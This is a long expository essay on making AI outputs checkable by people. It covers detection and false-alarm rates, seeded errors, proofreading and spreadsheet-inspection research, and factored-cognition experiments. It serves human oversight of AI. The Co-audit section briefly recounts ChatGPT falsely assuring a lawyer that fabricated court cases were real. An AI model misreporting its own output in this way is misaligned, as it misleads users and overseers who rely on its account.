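# Designing checkable intermediate artifacts so that people can verify AI outputs

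## What a checkable artifact is and how checking is measured

People often have to check the reports, spreadsheets, analyses and programs that AI systems produce before anyone uses them. How well the check works depends partly on the person checking and partly on what the system provides. A checkable artifact is output that the system produces on the way to its final answer, or alongside it, and whose correctness a person can judge without redoing the whole task. A quoted source passage, a database query or an intermediate sum can serve as one.

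Husain (2026), in *“It’s Hard to Eval” Is a Product Smell*, compares two versions of a company's data agent, an AI system that queries the company's databases. Both are asked for last quarter's net revenue from one product. The first replies only "$4.21M", so the reader must either trust the number or repeat the analysis. The better version returns the same number with the definition of net revenue (gross sales minus returns and discounts), the query, a breakdown by region and a link to the vetted quarterly report it used as a model. It also lists what it could not confirm. The $0.7 million for returns is an estimate, because the quarter's returns data had not loaded, and 183 of 12,480 customers appear in the billing records but not in the customer database. The $4.21M may still be wrong, but the reader knows where to look for errors. Both versions are design sketches from Husain's consulting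 work, and nobody has counted how many more errors people catch with the second.

### What makes an artifact easy to check

A person can judge a good artifact from the artifact itself and the evidence next to it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) argues that ordinary prose makes this hard. A scientific paper presents a network of claims, evidence and assumptions as linear text, and every reviewer has to rebuild the network before judging any part of it. Ma proposes that authors also publish the network, as a "blueprint" in which each claim links to what supports it. The author does this work once, and it saves every later reader some effort.

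Judging the artifact must also take less work than redoing the task. Another of Husain's cases is a tool that reads a patient's chart and writes a fifty-page expert report for a workers' compensation claim. The doctor who signs the report has to go back through the chart to trust it, which can take as long as writing the report. Husain advised the founder to have the tool pull out single facts, with links to the pages they came from, and point out conflicts, such as a leg-raise test that one examiner recorded as positive and another as negative. The doctor accepts or dismisses each finding, and the tool then builds the report from the accepted findings.

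Finally, errors in the artifact have to be visible. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (Qian and Ge, 2026) constructs an example in which an AI research agent reports a score of 58.1 on a mathematics benchmark, against 52.3 for the older method. Both numbers are accurate, but the two runs used different versions of the test data, so the 5.8-point gain doesn't show that the new method is better. A reviewer who reruns the new method, which takes about 40 minutes of computing, gets 58.1 again and misses the flaw. If the agent lists the settings beside each score, the reviewer can see the mismatch between "test" and "test_v1" in about three seconds (both times are illustrative).

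Qian and Ge distinguish the effort of preparing an artifact, the effort of checking it, and the effort of finding out whether the check deserves trust. The last is needed because an artifact can pass its check without supporting the claim. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes the claim an author makes, the artifact a tool runs and the verdict the tool returns. If a script tests an algebraic identity only for a = 2 and b = 3, a pass shows only that the identity holds for those two values. Similarly, the data agent's query could run without errors but add up the wrong quarter. Somebody therefore has to compare the artifact with the claim as well as read the verdict.

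### Counting the errors that remain

The example from here on is a literature review. A research team gives an AI system 40 papers. The system fills in a table with 25 fields per paper (sample size, dose, outcome and so on), or 1,000 fields in total, and then writes a summary from the table. Assume that 30 of the fields are wrong. The prevalence, which is the share of wrong items among all the items a person checks, is then 3%.

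A checker now goes through the table. The detection rate is the share of the errors present that the checker finds. At 80%, the checker finds 24 errors and leaves 6. In general:

residual errors = N × share wrong × (1 − detection rate)

In the example, 1,000 × 0.03 × (1 − 0.80) = 6 errors remain. The formula assumes that the checker fixes every error found and introduces no new ones.

Both percentages are assumptions. The actual figure behind the 80% varies a good deal with the person and the kind of error, and the 3% is probably too low. The system in *EviSearch* (2026), which extracts data from clinical trial reports, got 91.70% of cells right on its own and 95.22% after people reviewed the doubtful ones. In a table of 1,000 fields, those rates would mean 83 errors before review and 48 after. In *SciLitBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-run literature reviews, only 4 of the 33 papers that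 reached the extraction stage were correct in every field evaluated. Even at a 3% error rate, errors scattered at random would affect about 21 of the 40 papers, so a team cannot expect to set aside a few bad rows and trust the rest.

According to the formula, residual errors can be reduced by making fewer errors or by finding more of them. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a simple model of search to connect the detection rate with the design of the output. If a checker takes κ minutes on average to find an existing error, the probability of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). When κ is five minutes, the detection rate after eight minutes of checking is about 80%. An artifact that halves κ gives the same rate in four minutes, or 96% in eight.

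Lijo then considers a worker who knows the AI's true error rate and weighs time spent checking against time lost to missed errors. If a defect takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair and 600 to clean up after it slips through, this worker sends out a defective draft about 0.85% of the time. The rate is the same whether the AI gets 2% or 30% of its drafts wrong, because the worker checks less when the AI is better. Halving the average search time, κ, halves this rate. The exact result depends on the assumed shape of the search curve, and Lijo finds that the rate drifts under other curves. Still, the result gives a reason to work on checkability even as models improve.

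### Telling right from wrong, and being willing to say "wrong"

A checker who marks all 1,000 fields as errors has a detection rate of 100% but hasn't helped anyone find the errors. Measuring checking therefore also requires the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct items that a checker marks as errors.

Together, the two rates separate the checker's sensitivity from the checker's criterion, which a single accuracy score mixes up. Sensitivity is the ability to tell wrong items from correct ones. The criterion, a term from psychology, is how much doubt the checker needs before marking an item wrong. The distinction comes from signal detection theory, a framework for decisions on uncertain evidence. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) illustrates it with two imaginary people in a memory test, whose rates can also describe two imaginary checkers of the 1,000-field table.

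| | Balanced checker | Suspicious checker |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 84% | 98% |
| False alarm rate | 16% | 50% |
| Errors found, of 30 | 25 | 29 |
| Errors left | 5 | 1 |
| Correct fields marked as wrong, of 970 | 155 | 485 |

The suspicious checker misses fewer errors than the balanced one but is no better at telling errors from correct fields. The usual measure of this ability, called sensitivity, is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the detection rate, F is the false alarm rate and z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Both checkers have a d′ of about 2. They differ in the criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is 0 for the balanced checker and about −1 for the suspicious one. A better artifact should raise d′, whereas an instruction to "be careful" may only lower c, leaving someone to recheck several hundred correct fields.

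Where the criterion should sit depends on the stakes. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the standard rule to the checking of AI-assisted work. In a simplified form that counts only the costs of mistakes, a checker should mark an item when the evidence is at least this many times likelier for a wrong item than for a correct one:

(share correct ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

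When 3% of outputs are wrong, correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by about 32 to 1. If missing an error is as harmful as raising a false alarm, the checker should require strong evidence before calling an output wrong. If missing an error is 32 times as harmful, any evidence that favors "wrong" over "correct" is enough.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied this framework to the oversight of AI, and later experiments suggest that it reveals effects that don't show up in accuracy scores. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some alone and others with an AI whose advice was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they declared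 a theme present. The participants were lay people solving word puzzles, so the size of the shift may not carry over to professional checking.

An AI checker can also become more likely to reject correct outputs while still catching nearly every error. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) asked five AI models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some correct and some that violated one stated requirement. The evidence needed to judge them was always on screen, and the study varied how elaborately the recommending AI described its own diligence. All five models caught 99% to 100% of the errors throughout, so they would look nearly perfect if only detection were measured. But one model's false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the description grew, while the rates of two stronger models barely changed.

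### Planting errors to measure detection

In real work nobody knows how many errors a table contains, so a team can't calculate the detection rate directly. The usual remedy is to insert errors on purpose, called seeded errors, and record where they are. Suppose the team changes 20 correct fields and the checker finds 16 of them, along with 24 genuine errors. The estimated detection rate is 16 ÷ 20 = 80%, so the estimated number of genuine errors is 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30, and about 6 of those remain undetected. Software engineers have long used this method to estimate how many bugs are left in a program.

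Twenty seeds give only a rough estimate, though. If people find 16 of 20, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, which puts the number of remaining errors between 1 and 19. A hundred seeds would narrow that estimate to about 3 to 10, but they would also raise the prevalence of errors in the table from 3% to 13%, and people may find a different share of errors when errors are more common.

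The method also assumes that seeded errors are about as hard to find as natural ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI reviewers on them. The models found nearly everything in the first batch, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text. On the final set, the best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions. This matters for artifact design because readers can inspect what is on the page far more easily than they can notice what is missing. The best system made 512 comments in all, but Litvak did not measure false alarms, so it is unknown how many of the comments that didn't match a planted error were right.

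*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses four versions of each paper, one untouched to measure false alarms and three with four planted errors each. Spreading the twelve errors over three copies keeps each copy closer to a typical paper. Peh and colleagues do something similar within a single document by placing true but surprising statements beside the errors, because scoring only the errors caught rewards checkers for being suspicious. When they told an AI model to state a falsehood in its draft, it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the planted error. They now use a program to insert the errors after the model has replied.

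### The co-audit proposal

In *Co-audit*, an early statement of the design problem, Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft Research described work with generative AI as a cycle in which the user writes a prompt, the model responds, and the user audits the response. After the audit, the user can be satisfied, find a mistake, or realize that the request itself was wrong. Many tools already helped users write prompts, and the researchers wanted matching tools to help with the audit, which they called co-audit tools. They expected the right design to depend on, among other things, how easily a user can see an error, how serious an error would be, and how much output there is to check.

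Their case study was spreadsheets. One prototype translates generated code back into plain steps. If a user asks for average monthly sales, it shows that the program will take the sales column and divide it by 12, and the user can object if the column already holds monthly figures. Another prototype, ColDeco, splits a generated formula into intermediate columns and groups the rows by how the program treated them. In their example, the program is meant to build initials from first, middle and last names. ColDeco separates the rows that produced initials from those that came out blank, so the user can look at two groups instead of a whole column.

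Gordon and colleagues also drew up ten principles for designers. These include citing reliable sources, directing attention to the most likely errors, and making sure a tool is worth the time people spend on it. The first principle is not to rely on a language model alone to audit itself. They cite the lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had supplied were real, was told they were, and was fined for filing them. They worried that a co-audit tool could itself encourage overreliance, which is the acceptance of AI output that is wrong. The group developed the principles in discussions at and after a one-day workshop and presented them as preliminary. They did not measure how many more errors people find when a design follows the principles.

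Researchers and engineers have developed five main approaches to what the checker should receive. The first is to split the task into small steps so that a person can judge each one separately. The second is to put an evidence passage, the stretch of source text behind a claim, next to the claim. The third is to have the work done twice and let a computer list the mismatches, so that a person decides only where the two versions differ. The fourth is to have a machine check a program or proof against a specification, a precise statement of what the program or proof must achieve, while people read the specification. The fifth is to have other AI systems do the checking and people audit a sample of their verdicts.

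## Which errors people catch and miss when they proofread

The simplest way to check AI output is to give a person the finished text and ask them to find the mistakes. The five approaches are all meant to improve on this, so plain reading is the baseline for judging them. Psychologists have studied proofreading for decades, usually by planting errors in a text and counting how many of them readers find. The detection rate depends heavily on the kind of error, and readers who find nine in ten errors of one kind can miss more than half of another.

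### Detection rates by kind of error

Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, gave four passages of about 350 words to 48 people, half aged 18 to 24 and half aged 64 to 79. Each passage contained eight misspellings, eight grammatical errors and eight errors of meaning. The errors of meaning were correctly spelled words that made the passage wrong. For example, one sentence swapped "smokers" and "nonsmokers", and another said snow was "never building up" on a mountain when it should have been piling up. Readers had seven minutes per passage, which is plenty of time. They found and corrected 76% of the misspellings, 63% of the grammatical errors and 39% of the errors of meaning.

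Those figures come from two of the four passages. In the other two, Shafto printed every error in bold italics, so the readers only had to correct it. Overall accuracy rose from 59% to 83%, and accuracy on errors of meaning rose the most, by 37 percentage points. Readers overlooked 39% of the unmarked errors but wrongly corrected only 7% of the marked ones. Most failures therefore came from not noticing the error, and people could usually correct it once they knew where it was. Shafto marked every error and nothing else, but an AI system that highlights doubtful passages will also highlight some correct ones and leave some errors unmarked, so it should help less.

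Readers miss some one-word errors much more often than others. *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?* (Huang and Staub, 2021) reviews eye-tracking experiments on this. In one, people read 36 test sentences mixed with 72 ordinary ones, one at a time, and after each test sentence they said whether anything was wrong with it. They noticed a repeated noun ("jumped off the swing swing") about 90% of the time, a missing "the" 67% of the time, and a repeated "the" 46% of the time.

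Longer texts give similar results. In *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, Harris and Perfetti (2016) adapted the Wikipedia article on Al Gore into 14 double-spaced pages with 40 misspellings, 10 repeated words and 10 missing words. Students who read it for both errors and content found 83% of the misspellings but only about half of the repeated and missing words.

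| Error | Share found | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated noun | 90% | Huang and Staub |
| Two neighboring words swapped | 86% | Huang and Staub |
| Misspelling | 83% | Harris and Perfetti |
| Misspelling | 76% | Shafto |
| Missing "the" | 67% | Huang and Staub |
| Grammatical error | 63% | Shafto |
| Missing word in a long text | 52% | Harris and Perfetti |
| Repeated word in a long text | 48% | Harris and Perfetti |
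| Repeated "the" | 46% | Huang and Staub |
| Wrong meaning | 39% | Shafto |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the texts and instructions differed and Shafto counted an error only if the reader also corrected it.

Misspellings are sometimes harder to notice than other errors. Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen (2023), in *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, had 211 Danish high school students read two texts for comprehension and underline any errors they noticed. The texts contained 100 errors, all of kinds that Danes or learners of Danish make. The students found 54% of them. They did best on misplaced words (71%) and worst on misspellings (33%), the reverse of the English results. But most of these misspellings sounded like the correct word when read aloud, and they were common ones that the students must often have seen before. Students also found more of the wrong verb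 forms that sounded different from the right form (68%) than of those that sounded the same (50%). Common errors also tend to sound right, so the study can't fully separate the effect of sound from the effect of familiarity.

The Danish students missed about 40% of the wrong indefinite articles in the texts, although they mostly knew the grammar. In a quiz after the reading, they chose the wrong article in only 6 of 844 answers. Choosing a checker who knows the subject is sensible, but that person may still overlook errors they know how to correct.

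### How a reader can look at an error and not see it

People miss some errors because they skip the word, but they also miss errors they look at directly. In Huang and Staub's experiments, readers' detection rate for a repeated "the" rose from 46% to 66% when they looked directly at both copies, so they still missed about a third.

Fast reading only partly explains why people miss errors. Slower readers found somewhat more repeated instances of "the" and more swapped words, but the correlations were weak (0.26 for repeated "the", which was only marginally significant, and 0.34 for swapped words). When people missed an error, they had not been reading that sentence unusually fast for them. In a small study, 17 children aged seven and eight read very slowly and seldom skipped the critical words, yet they reported only 18% of the repeated instances of "the", about as often as they reported an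 error in a correct sentence.

Huang and Staub favor an explanation called rational inference. The idea is that a reader tries to recover what the writer meant and treats the perceived words as evidence that may contain mistakes, either the writer's or the reader's own. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intended sentence:

P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(intended) × P(perceived | intended)

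The first term on the right is how likely the intended sentence was to begin with, and the second is how likely it was to come across in the form the reader perceived. Readers tend to overlook an error when the correct version is very probable and the slip that produced the error is common.

When a reader seems to see "the the", the page may contain only one "the". People see the next word out of the corner of the eye before they look at it directly, so they could register the same word twice. Suppose this happens once in 1,000 times, and writers actually repeat the word once in 10,000 times (both numbers are invented). A reader who seems to see two is then about ten times more likely to be looking at one, so it makes sense to ignore the repetition. If readers register a noun twice much less often, say once in 100,000 times, and writers repeat it as often as "the", then a reader who seems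 to see "swing swing" is about ten times more likely to be looking at a real repetition.

Experiments on odd sentences fit this account. When people read "The mother gave the candle the daughter", they tend to supply a missing "to" and understand that the daughter got the candle. They are much less willing to remove the "to" from "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", presumably because writers drop words more often than they add them. People also repair fewer sentences when many of the other sentences are implausible, so what they expect of the source affects which errors they notice.

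Huang and Staub discuss a problem with the idea that readers perceive an error and then correct it. Correcting an error should make readers hesitate for a moment, but when people missed a repeated "the", their eyes moved as they did over a correct sentence, with no measurable pause or extra glances back. Huang and Staub suggest that readers can hold two or more words in mind before fitting them into the sentence, and can settle on the sensible reading before their eyes would stop. They leave open whether recordings of brain activity would show a trace of the error. In practice, eye tracking would not reveal which errors a reader had missed, and the reader would have no feeling of doubt to act on.

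A rival theory is that people recognize several words at once and sometimes lose track of their order. This could explain why they miss swapped words, as in "The white was cat big", but it doesn't easily explain why they miss omitted words, or why they notice repeated nouns and a repeated "the" at such different rates.

Rational inference also implies that readers should miss more errors in predictable words than in unexpected ones. Harris and Perfetti tested this by putting the same misspelling after a phrase that made the word easy to guess ("solar sistem") or hard to guess ("cosmos sistem"). Readers found about 80% of the misspellings in the predictable words and 86% in the others. The difference is modest, but it went in the same direction in all three of their experiments.

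Those experiments differed only in the instructions. People told to read for both content and errors found 83% of misspellings, and people told to prioritize finding errors found 84%. When the instructions presented the task as a comprehension test and mentioned errors only in a note at the bottom, the rate fell to 71%, and readers found only about a third of the repeated and missing words. That figure excludes 14 people who marked no errors. Asking people to look for errors evidently helps, but telling them to make it their priority adds little.

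### Familiar text

Evidence is mixed on whether familiar text is harder to proofread, and some of it suggests that familiar text is easier. Popular advice holds that people can't proofread their own work because they see what they expect instead of what is on the page. If that were right, any familiar text should be harder to check.

In *Proofreading familiar text*, Levy (1983) found that people who read a passage before proofreading it detected more spelling errors within a limited time than people who were new to it. A follow-up with the same title removed a possible flaw in the first experiments and again found that people detected errors faster and more accurately in familiar passages. It attributed the advantage to more efficient processing and found no sign that readers had stopped analyzing the letters or the meaning.

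According to Harris and Perfetti's summary, Pilotti and Chodorow found in 2012 that people detected fewer errors as they became more familiar with a text, the opposite of Levy's result. Pilotti and Chodorow suspected that the materials explained the difference. Readers in both studies first studied whole essays, but Levy's then proofread a whole essay, while Pilotti and Chodorow's proofread separate sentences. Other experiments by Pilotti's group suggest that how people become familiar with a text also matters. Typing out a passage helped people spot misspellings in it later, but writing their own essay from the information in it did not.

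On this evidence, a team has little reason to exclude someone from checking an AI report just because they have already read a draft. The experiments mostly tested people on passages they hadn't written, so it remains unclear how well people check their own work.

### Finding one error can hide the next

Radiologists have long known that a doctor who finds one abnormality on an X-ray is more likely to miss a second. They called this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that the first find satisfies the searcher. Barach (2018), in *Satisfaction of Search (SOS) impacts proofreading performance*, found the same effect with typos. People searched sets of words containing one or two misspellings, some easy to spot ("mjaor") and some hard ("mitsake"), and found a smaller share of them when there were two.

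Eye tracking showed that after finding the easy typo, people spent less time looking at the hard one, were less likely to return to it, and ended the search sooner after looking at it. This suggests that the effect comes from a less thorough search, although there are other explanations. For example, keeping the first typo in mind may use up some of the searcher's attention.

*From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, a review of this research, divides missed targets into those the searcher never looked at and those the searcher looked at but failed to recognize or wrongly dismissed. In simplified laboratory displays, people had never looked at about half of the second targets they missed. Misses of this kind appear to be a small part of the problem in chest and abdominal images, because radiologists know where abnormalities are likely to be and look there. Directing a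 checker's eyes to the right place may therefore help little if the checker then looks at it only briefly.

Barach's participants searched unconnected words and could stop when they liked. Someone proofreading a report may behave differently, especially after being told to expect many errors. Still, it seems wise to let software remove typos and formatting faults before a person reads for substance, so that the person's effort doesn't go to trivial errors. If seeded errors are more conspicuous than natural ones, finding them might also make a checker less likely to find the rest.

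### Errors of logic in spreadsheets and code

A checker can see a misspelling by looking at the word alone, but a spreadsheet formula with correct syntax can still calculate the wrong thing. To find that error, the checker has to understand what the formula is for. Much of the work of checking AI output is therefore more like inspecting spreadsheets than looking for misspellings.

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) asked 60 information systems students to inspect a spreadsheet with eight seeded errors, first alone and then in 20 groups of three. Panko took steps to keep them from rushing. Individuals found 63% of the errors, and the groups reported 83%. But the groups found no errors in their meetings that their members had not already found alone, and one group failed to report an error that a member had found. The whole gain came from pooling the three members'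 lists, which makes it doubtful that the meetings were needed.

Pooling also helped less than a simple calculation would predict. If three people each miss 37% of the errors independently, all three will miss about 5% of them (0.37³), so the groups should have found about 95%. They found fewer because people tend to miss the same errors. These shared misses are an example of correlated errors, which two workers or checkers share more often than they would by chance.

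Differences in difficulty between errors are enough to produce this. Suppose an individual finds half of the errors 95% of the time and the other half only 31% of the time. The average is 63%, as in Panko's experiment. Three people working separately will find nearly all of the easy errors and 1 − 0.69³, or 67%, of the hard ones, which is about 84% overall. These rates are invented, but the example also shows why Panko found the largest gains on the hardest errors, since a second or third reader adds little where the first already finds nearly everything.

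The 63% is typical. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, Panko (2016) counts nine experiments on spreadsheet inspection, with more than 1,000 participants in total and an average detection rate of 60%. As in proofreading, detection rates vary widely between errors. In one of the experiments, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 10% of them found each of the three hardest errors, and half of the errors had detection rates below 40%. More than 40% of the developers missed even the simplest error, and nobody found all 14. In another study, people with more spreadsheet experience finished sooner than those with less but found no more errors.

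Panko also warns about omissions, where the person who built the spreadsheet left out a necessary part. Omissions made up 31% of the errors in one experiment on building spreadsheets, and inspectors tend to find very few omissions. Readers miss a dropped "the" about a third of the time, even though the rest of the sentence shows that it should be there, and a cost missing from a budget may leave no such clue.

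Software companies have the most experience with organized checking in this literature. In code inspection, a method that Michael Fagan developed at IBM in the 1970s, a team of three to eight people reads a section of a program without running it. The author first explains to the team what each part of the code is for, and the inspectors then study it individually. Panko puts the detection rate at 60% to 80% for teams and 20% to 40% for a single inspector. An earlier review, *Thinking is Bad* (2008), gives 50% to 60% for individuals checking either software or spreadsheets, so the figure for single inspectors is uncertain. Both reviews report that detection falls when people read too fast.

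The recommended inspection speed is about 100 lines of code an hour. Panko advises individual inspectors to stop after about an hour because detection drops sharply in longer sessions. The limit in the 2008 review is about two hours and 200 lines. At 100 lines an hour, one person needs 20 hours to inspect a 2,000-line program, spread over many sittings.

### Checkers think they find more than they do

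The students in Panko's experiment were overconfident about their inspections when they worked alone. Panko later wrote that every study that had looked for overconfidence about spreadsheet errors had found it. In one unpublished study, developers who were asked whether their spreadsheets contained errors tended to reply that they didn't see how, given how much time they had spent testing. When asked whether they had spent 20% to 40% of their working time on testing, roughly what Panko recommends, they said that would be crazy.

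Panko attributes checkers' overconfidence to the fact that they remember the errors they found and fixed but have no memory of the ones they missed. Huang and Staub's results support this, at least for small words, since readers who missed an error behaved as if they had read a correct sentence. A long list of corrections may therefore make a checker more confident without being a good indication of how many errors remain.

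People shouldn't check only the items that look suspicious. Panko describes a study of people solving statistical problems in which many of the undetected errors had aroused no suspicion. Participants found many of the errors they did catch by pausing to review recent work for no particular reason. These routine checks were far from complete, but they caught errors that participants had not suspected.

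Measurement is the other remedy. Programmers who follow a method called the Personal Software Process log their own errors, and Panko reports that the totals usually shock them. Errors planted on purpose can give a checker the same kind of feedback.

### How far the results apply to AI output

None of these experiments used text written by an AI system. The highest detection rates were for misspellings and doubled words, which AI text seldom contains. AI errors are more often fluent sentences with a wrong number or a claim that goes beyond the source. Shafto's errors of meaning are the closest match, and readers found and corrected 39% of them. At that rate, the checker of the 1,000-field table would find about 12 of the 30 wrong fields and miss 18, compared with 6 missed at the 80% rate assumed earlier.

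Predictability probably makes errors in AI text harder to catch. Language models generate words that are likely in context, so readers will often half expect a model's wrong word. Harris and Perfetti showed that readers miss more misspellings in expected words, and rational inference suggests that the same should hold for wrong words. Readers should also be quicker to assume that an odd phrase means something sensible when its source is usually right. These are extrapolations from experiments on small errors in short texts, and the size of the effect in AI reports is unknown.

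The participants and the texts were unusual too. Many of the participants were students with nothing at stake. A specialist in the subject might catch errors of meaning that a student would miss, and Shafto found that people with larger vocabularies did better, but experience with spreadsheets did not improve detection. Errors were also far more common than in most finished work, with about one for every 15 words in both Shafto's passages and the Danish texts. People may find a smaller share when errors are rare. In most of the experiments, the readers also knew to look for errors.

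The more basic difference is that a careful reader could, in principle, have found nearly all of the planted errors from the page alone. "Never building up" clashes with the rest of its sentence, and the swapped "smokers" and "nonsmokers" clash with what most people know. Some AI errors can be found the same way, such as when a summary gives a total of 1,250 patients but the table adds up to 1,150. But if the AI system records a sample size of 184 for a trial that enrolled 148 people, nothing in the table looks wrong, so a checker who reads only the table can't find the error, however carefully they read.

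## The case for splitting work into small steps judged one at a time

An AI system can present its work as a series of small steps instead of one long text. Supporters of this approach hope that people can judge each step with little knowledge of the rest, and that their combined judgments would reliably check the whole, even if none of them could have done the work themselves.

### Factored cognition

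*Factored Cognition*, a project page from the nonprofit research group Ought, explains the idea with a thought experiment. In 15 minutes at a computer, a person can look up facts and do calculations, but can't learn enough physics to answer a specialist's question. The person could answer much harder questions with help from up to 100 equally capable assistants, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive immediately. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, and so on, the group might solve very hard problems, although nobody in it works for more than 15 minutes or understands the whole problem.

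Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, based a training method on the same idea. A person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of an AI assistant, developers train a new assistant to give the same answers directly, and the cycle repeats with the better assistant. In a 2018 talk, Ought argued that people would have more reason to trust a system built this way, because any bad result would have to come from reasoning steps they had endorsed. The speaker added that this was far from a guarantee.

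In Ought's design, each person sees one question, keeps notes, and either replies or asks sub-questions, which go to other people. They have no other contact. Some tasks split easily this way, such as estimating an unknown quantity by finding upper and lower bounds for its components and combining them. Ought expected more trouble with problems that people learn to solve over a long time, such as an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. By then the reader has built up concepts and habits that strangers with 15 minutes each would have to put in writing.

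Checking a solution should be easier to split into small steps than finding one. An AI system can solve a problem by any method and then write out the solution as steps, so people only have to judge the steps.

### A claim, its parts and the step that joins them

Suppose the AI system's summary of the 40 papers claims that patients do better on the higher dose of a painkiller. It supports the claim with three sub-claims:

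- Twelve of the 40 trials compared two doses.
- In nine of the twelve, patients on the higher dose reported less pain.
- In the other three, both groups reported about the same amount of pain.

A checker can compare each sub-claim with the table or the papers without knowing much about medicine. But someone also has to judge whether the three sub-claims, if true, are enough to establish the claim. They aren't, because none of them covers side effects, and patients on the higher dose may have had less pain and still been worse off. If nobody makes this fourth judgment, every sub-claim can pass while the claim is false.

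### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay to find out how much people can do when each has only ten minutes. The 103 volunteers were programmers, and they worked on math puzzles from Project Euler, which people solve by writing code. The first player read the puzzle, made notes in a shared document and wrote some code, and then a new player took over. The volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four.

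The organizers estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. Relay players together spent an average of 72 minutes on each puzzle, which looks poor, but the time was spread unevenly and only 25 puzzles had chains of more than five people. The organizers did not run a proper comparison with people working alone, and they thought players might improve with practice. They concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone.

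The longest chain had 41 players. A one-line bug in its code was still there at the end, probably because ten minutes was too little time to understand the program and find the fault. One participant later recalled opening ten-page documents and spending the whole turn reading them. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. An AI system that splits its work so that people can check it should write steps that a newcomer can understand without knowing the history.

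### Judging arguments about movie reviews

Ought's 2020 experiment is closer to checking, because participants judged arguments that someone else had written. An expert read a movie review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a case for the claim from sub-claims, each backed by quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes that undermined the case. Each judge saw only one step and never the review. Some judges estimated how likely a sub-claim was, given its quotes. Others assumed all the sub-claims were true and estimated how likely the main claim was.

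The analysis covers 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Each argument had about four steps, and each step received seven or eight judgments. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. People who saw the claims without any evidence did no better than chance, guessing right on 20 of 51.

Under the strictest rule, a step failed if almost any judge gave it less than a 23% chance of being true. Ought then rejected 24 of the 25 false claims (96%), but also 14 of the 24 true ones (58%). Ought chose this rule after seeing the data, so these figures probably overstate how well the method works. Under a more ordinary rule, which failed a step if roughly a quarter of its judges gave it less than a 50% chance, nine false claims passed and 12 true ones failed. Its accuracy was less than 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

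The results depended heavily on the rule because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Evans (2020), in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. The researcher Wei Dai later found nothing more recent and asked whether Ought had followed up these inconclusive results.

Ought also examined the nine false claims that had passed under the ordinary rule. In eight, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its sub-claims were that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history, and no sub-claim connected the excitement to the politics. The second expert could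 not point out this gap, because the rules allowed only quotes from the review, and no quote could show that the connection was missing.

Other failures occurred because a short quote couldn't include enough context. One reviewer called a group of activists "rich kids" and "brats", which judges took as evidence that they were in high school. The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but the clues were scattered across it. The same problem made some true claims look unsupported. For example, a review can convey that a film is good through two paragraphs of description without saying so in any one sentence.

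### How the display of steps affects checking

How a screen displays the same steps can affect how many errors people find. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had 125 university students check four- to seven-step solutions to grade-school math problems. One group read the solutions as plain text, and the others used one of three interactive displays: the text shown one step at a time, lines of pseudo-code (a simplified program), or a graph in which arrows connect the quantities.

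| Display | Correct verdicts | Wrong step located |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The verdict scores are less impressive than they look, because each student saw nine wrong solutions and only one correct one. A student who answered "incorrect" ten times without reading would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. They wanted to include all nine kinds of error and worried that adding eight more correct solutions would tire the students.

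The scores imply a detection rate of 71% to 82% for plain text and 84% to 95% for the graph, depending on how students judged the one correct solution. The false alarm rate is almost unknown because only about 30 students used each display and each judged a single correct solution. So the graph may have made students more likely to call any solution wrong, as well as better at spotting errors. The location scores are better evidence, because a student who guessed among four to seven steps would be right only 14% to 25% of the time.

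All three interactive displays did significantly better than plain text, but the differences among them and the small savings in time could be due to chance. The interactive displays also added a summary of the problem and gave each quantity its own color, while the plain text was already split into steps. The study therefore supports using a clearer layout but can't show that splitting the work helped.

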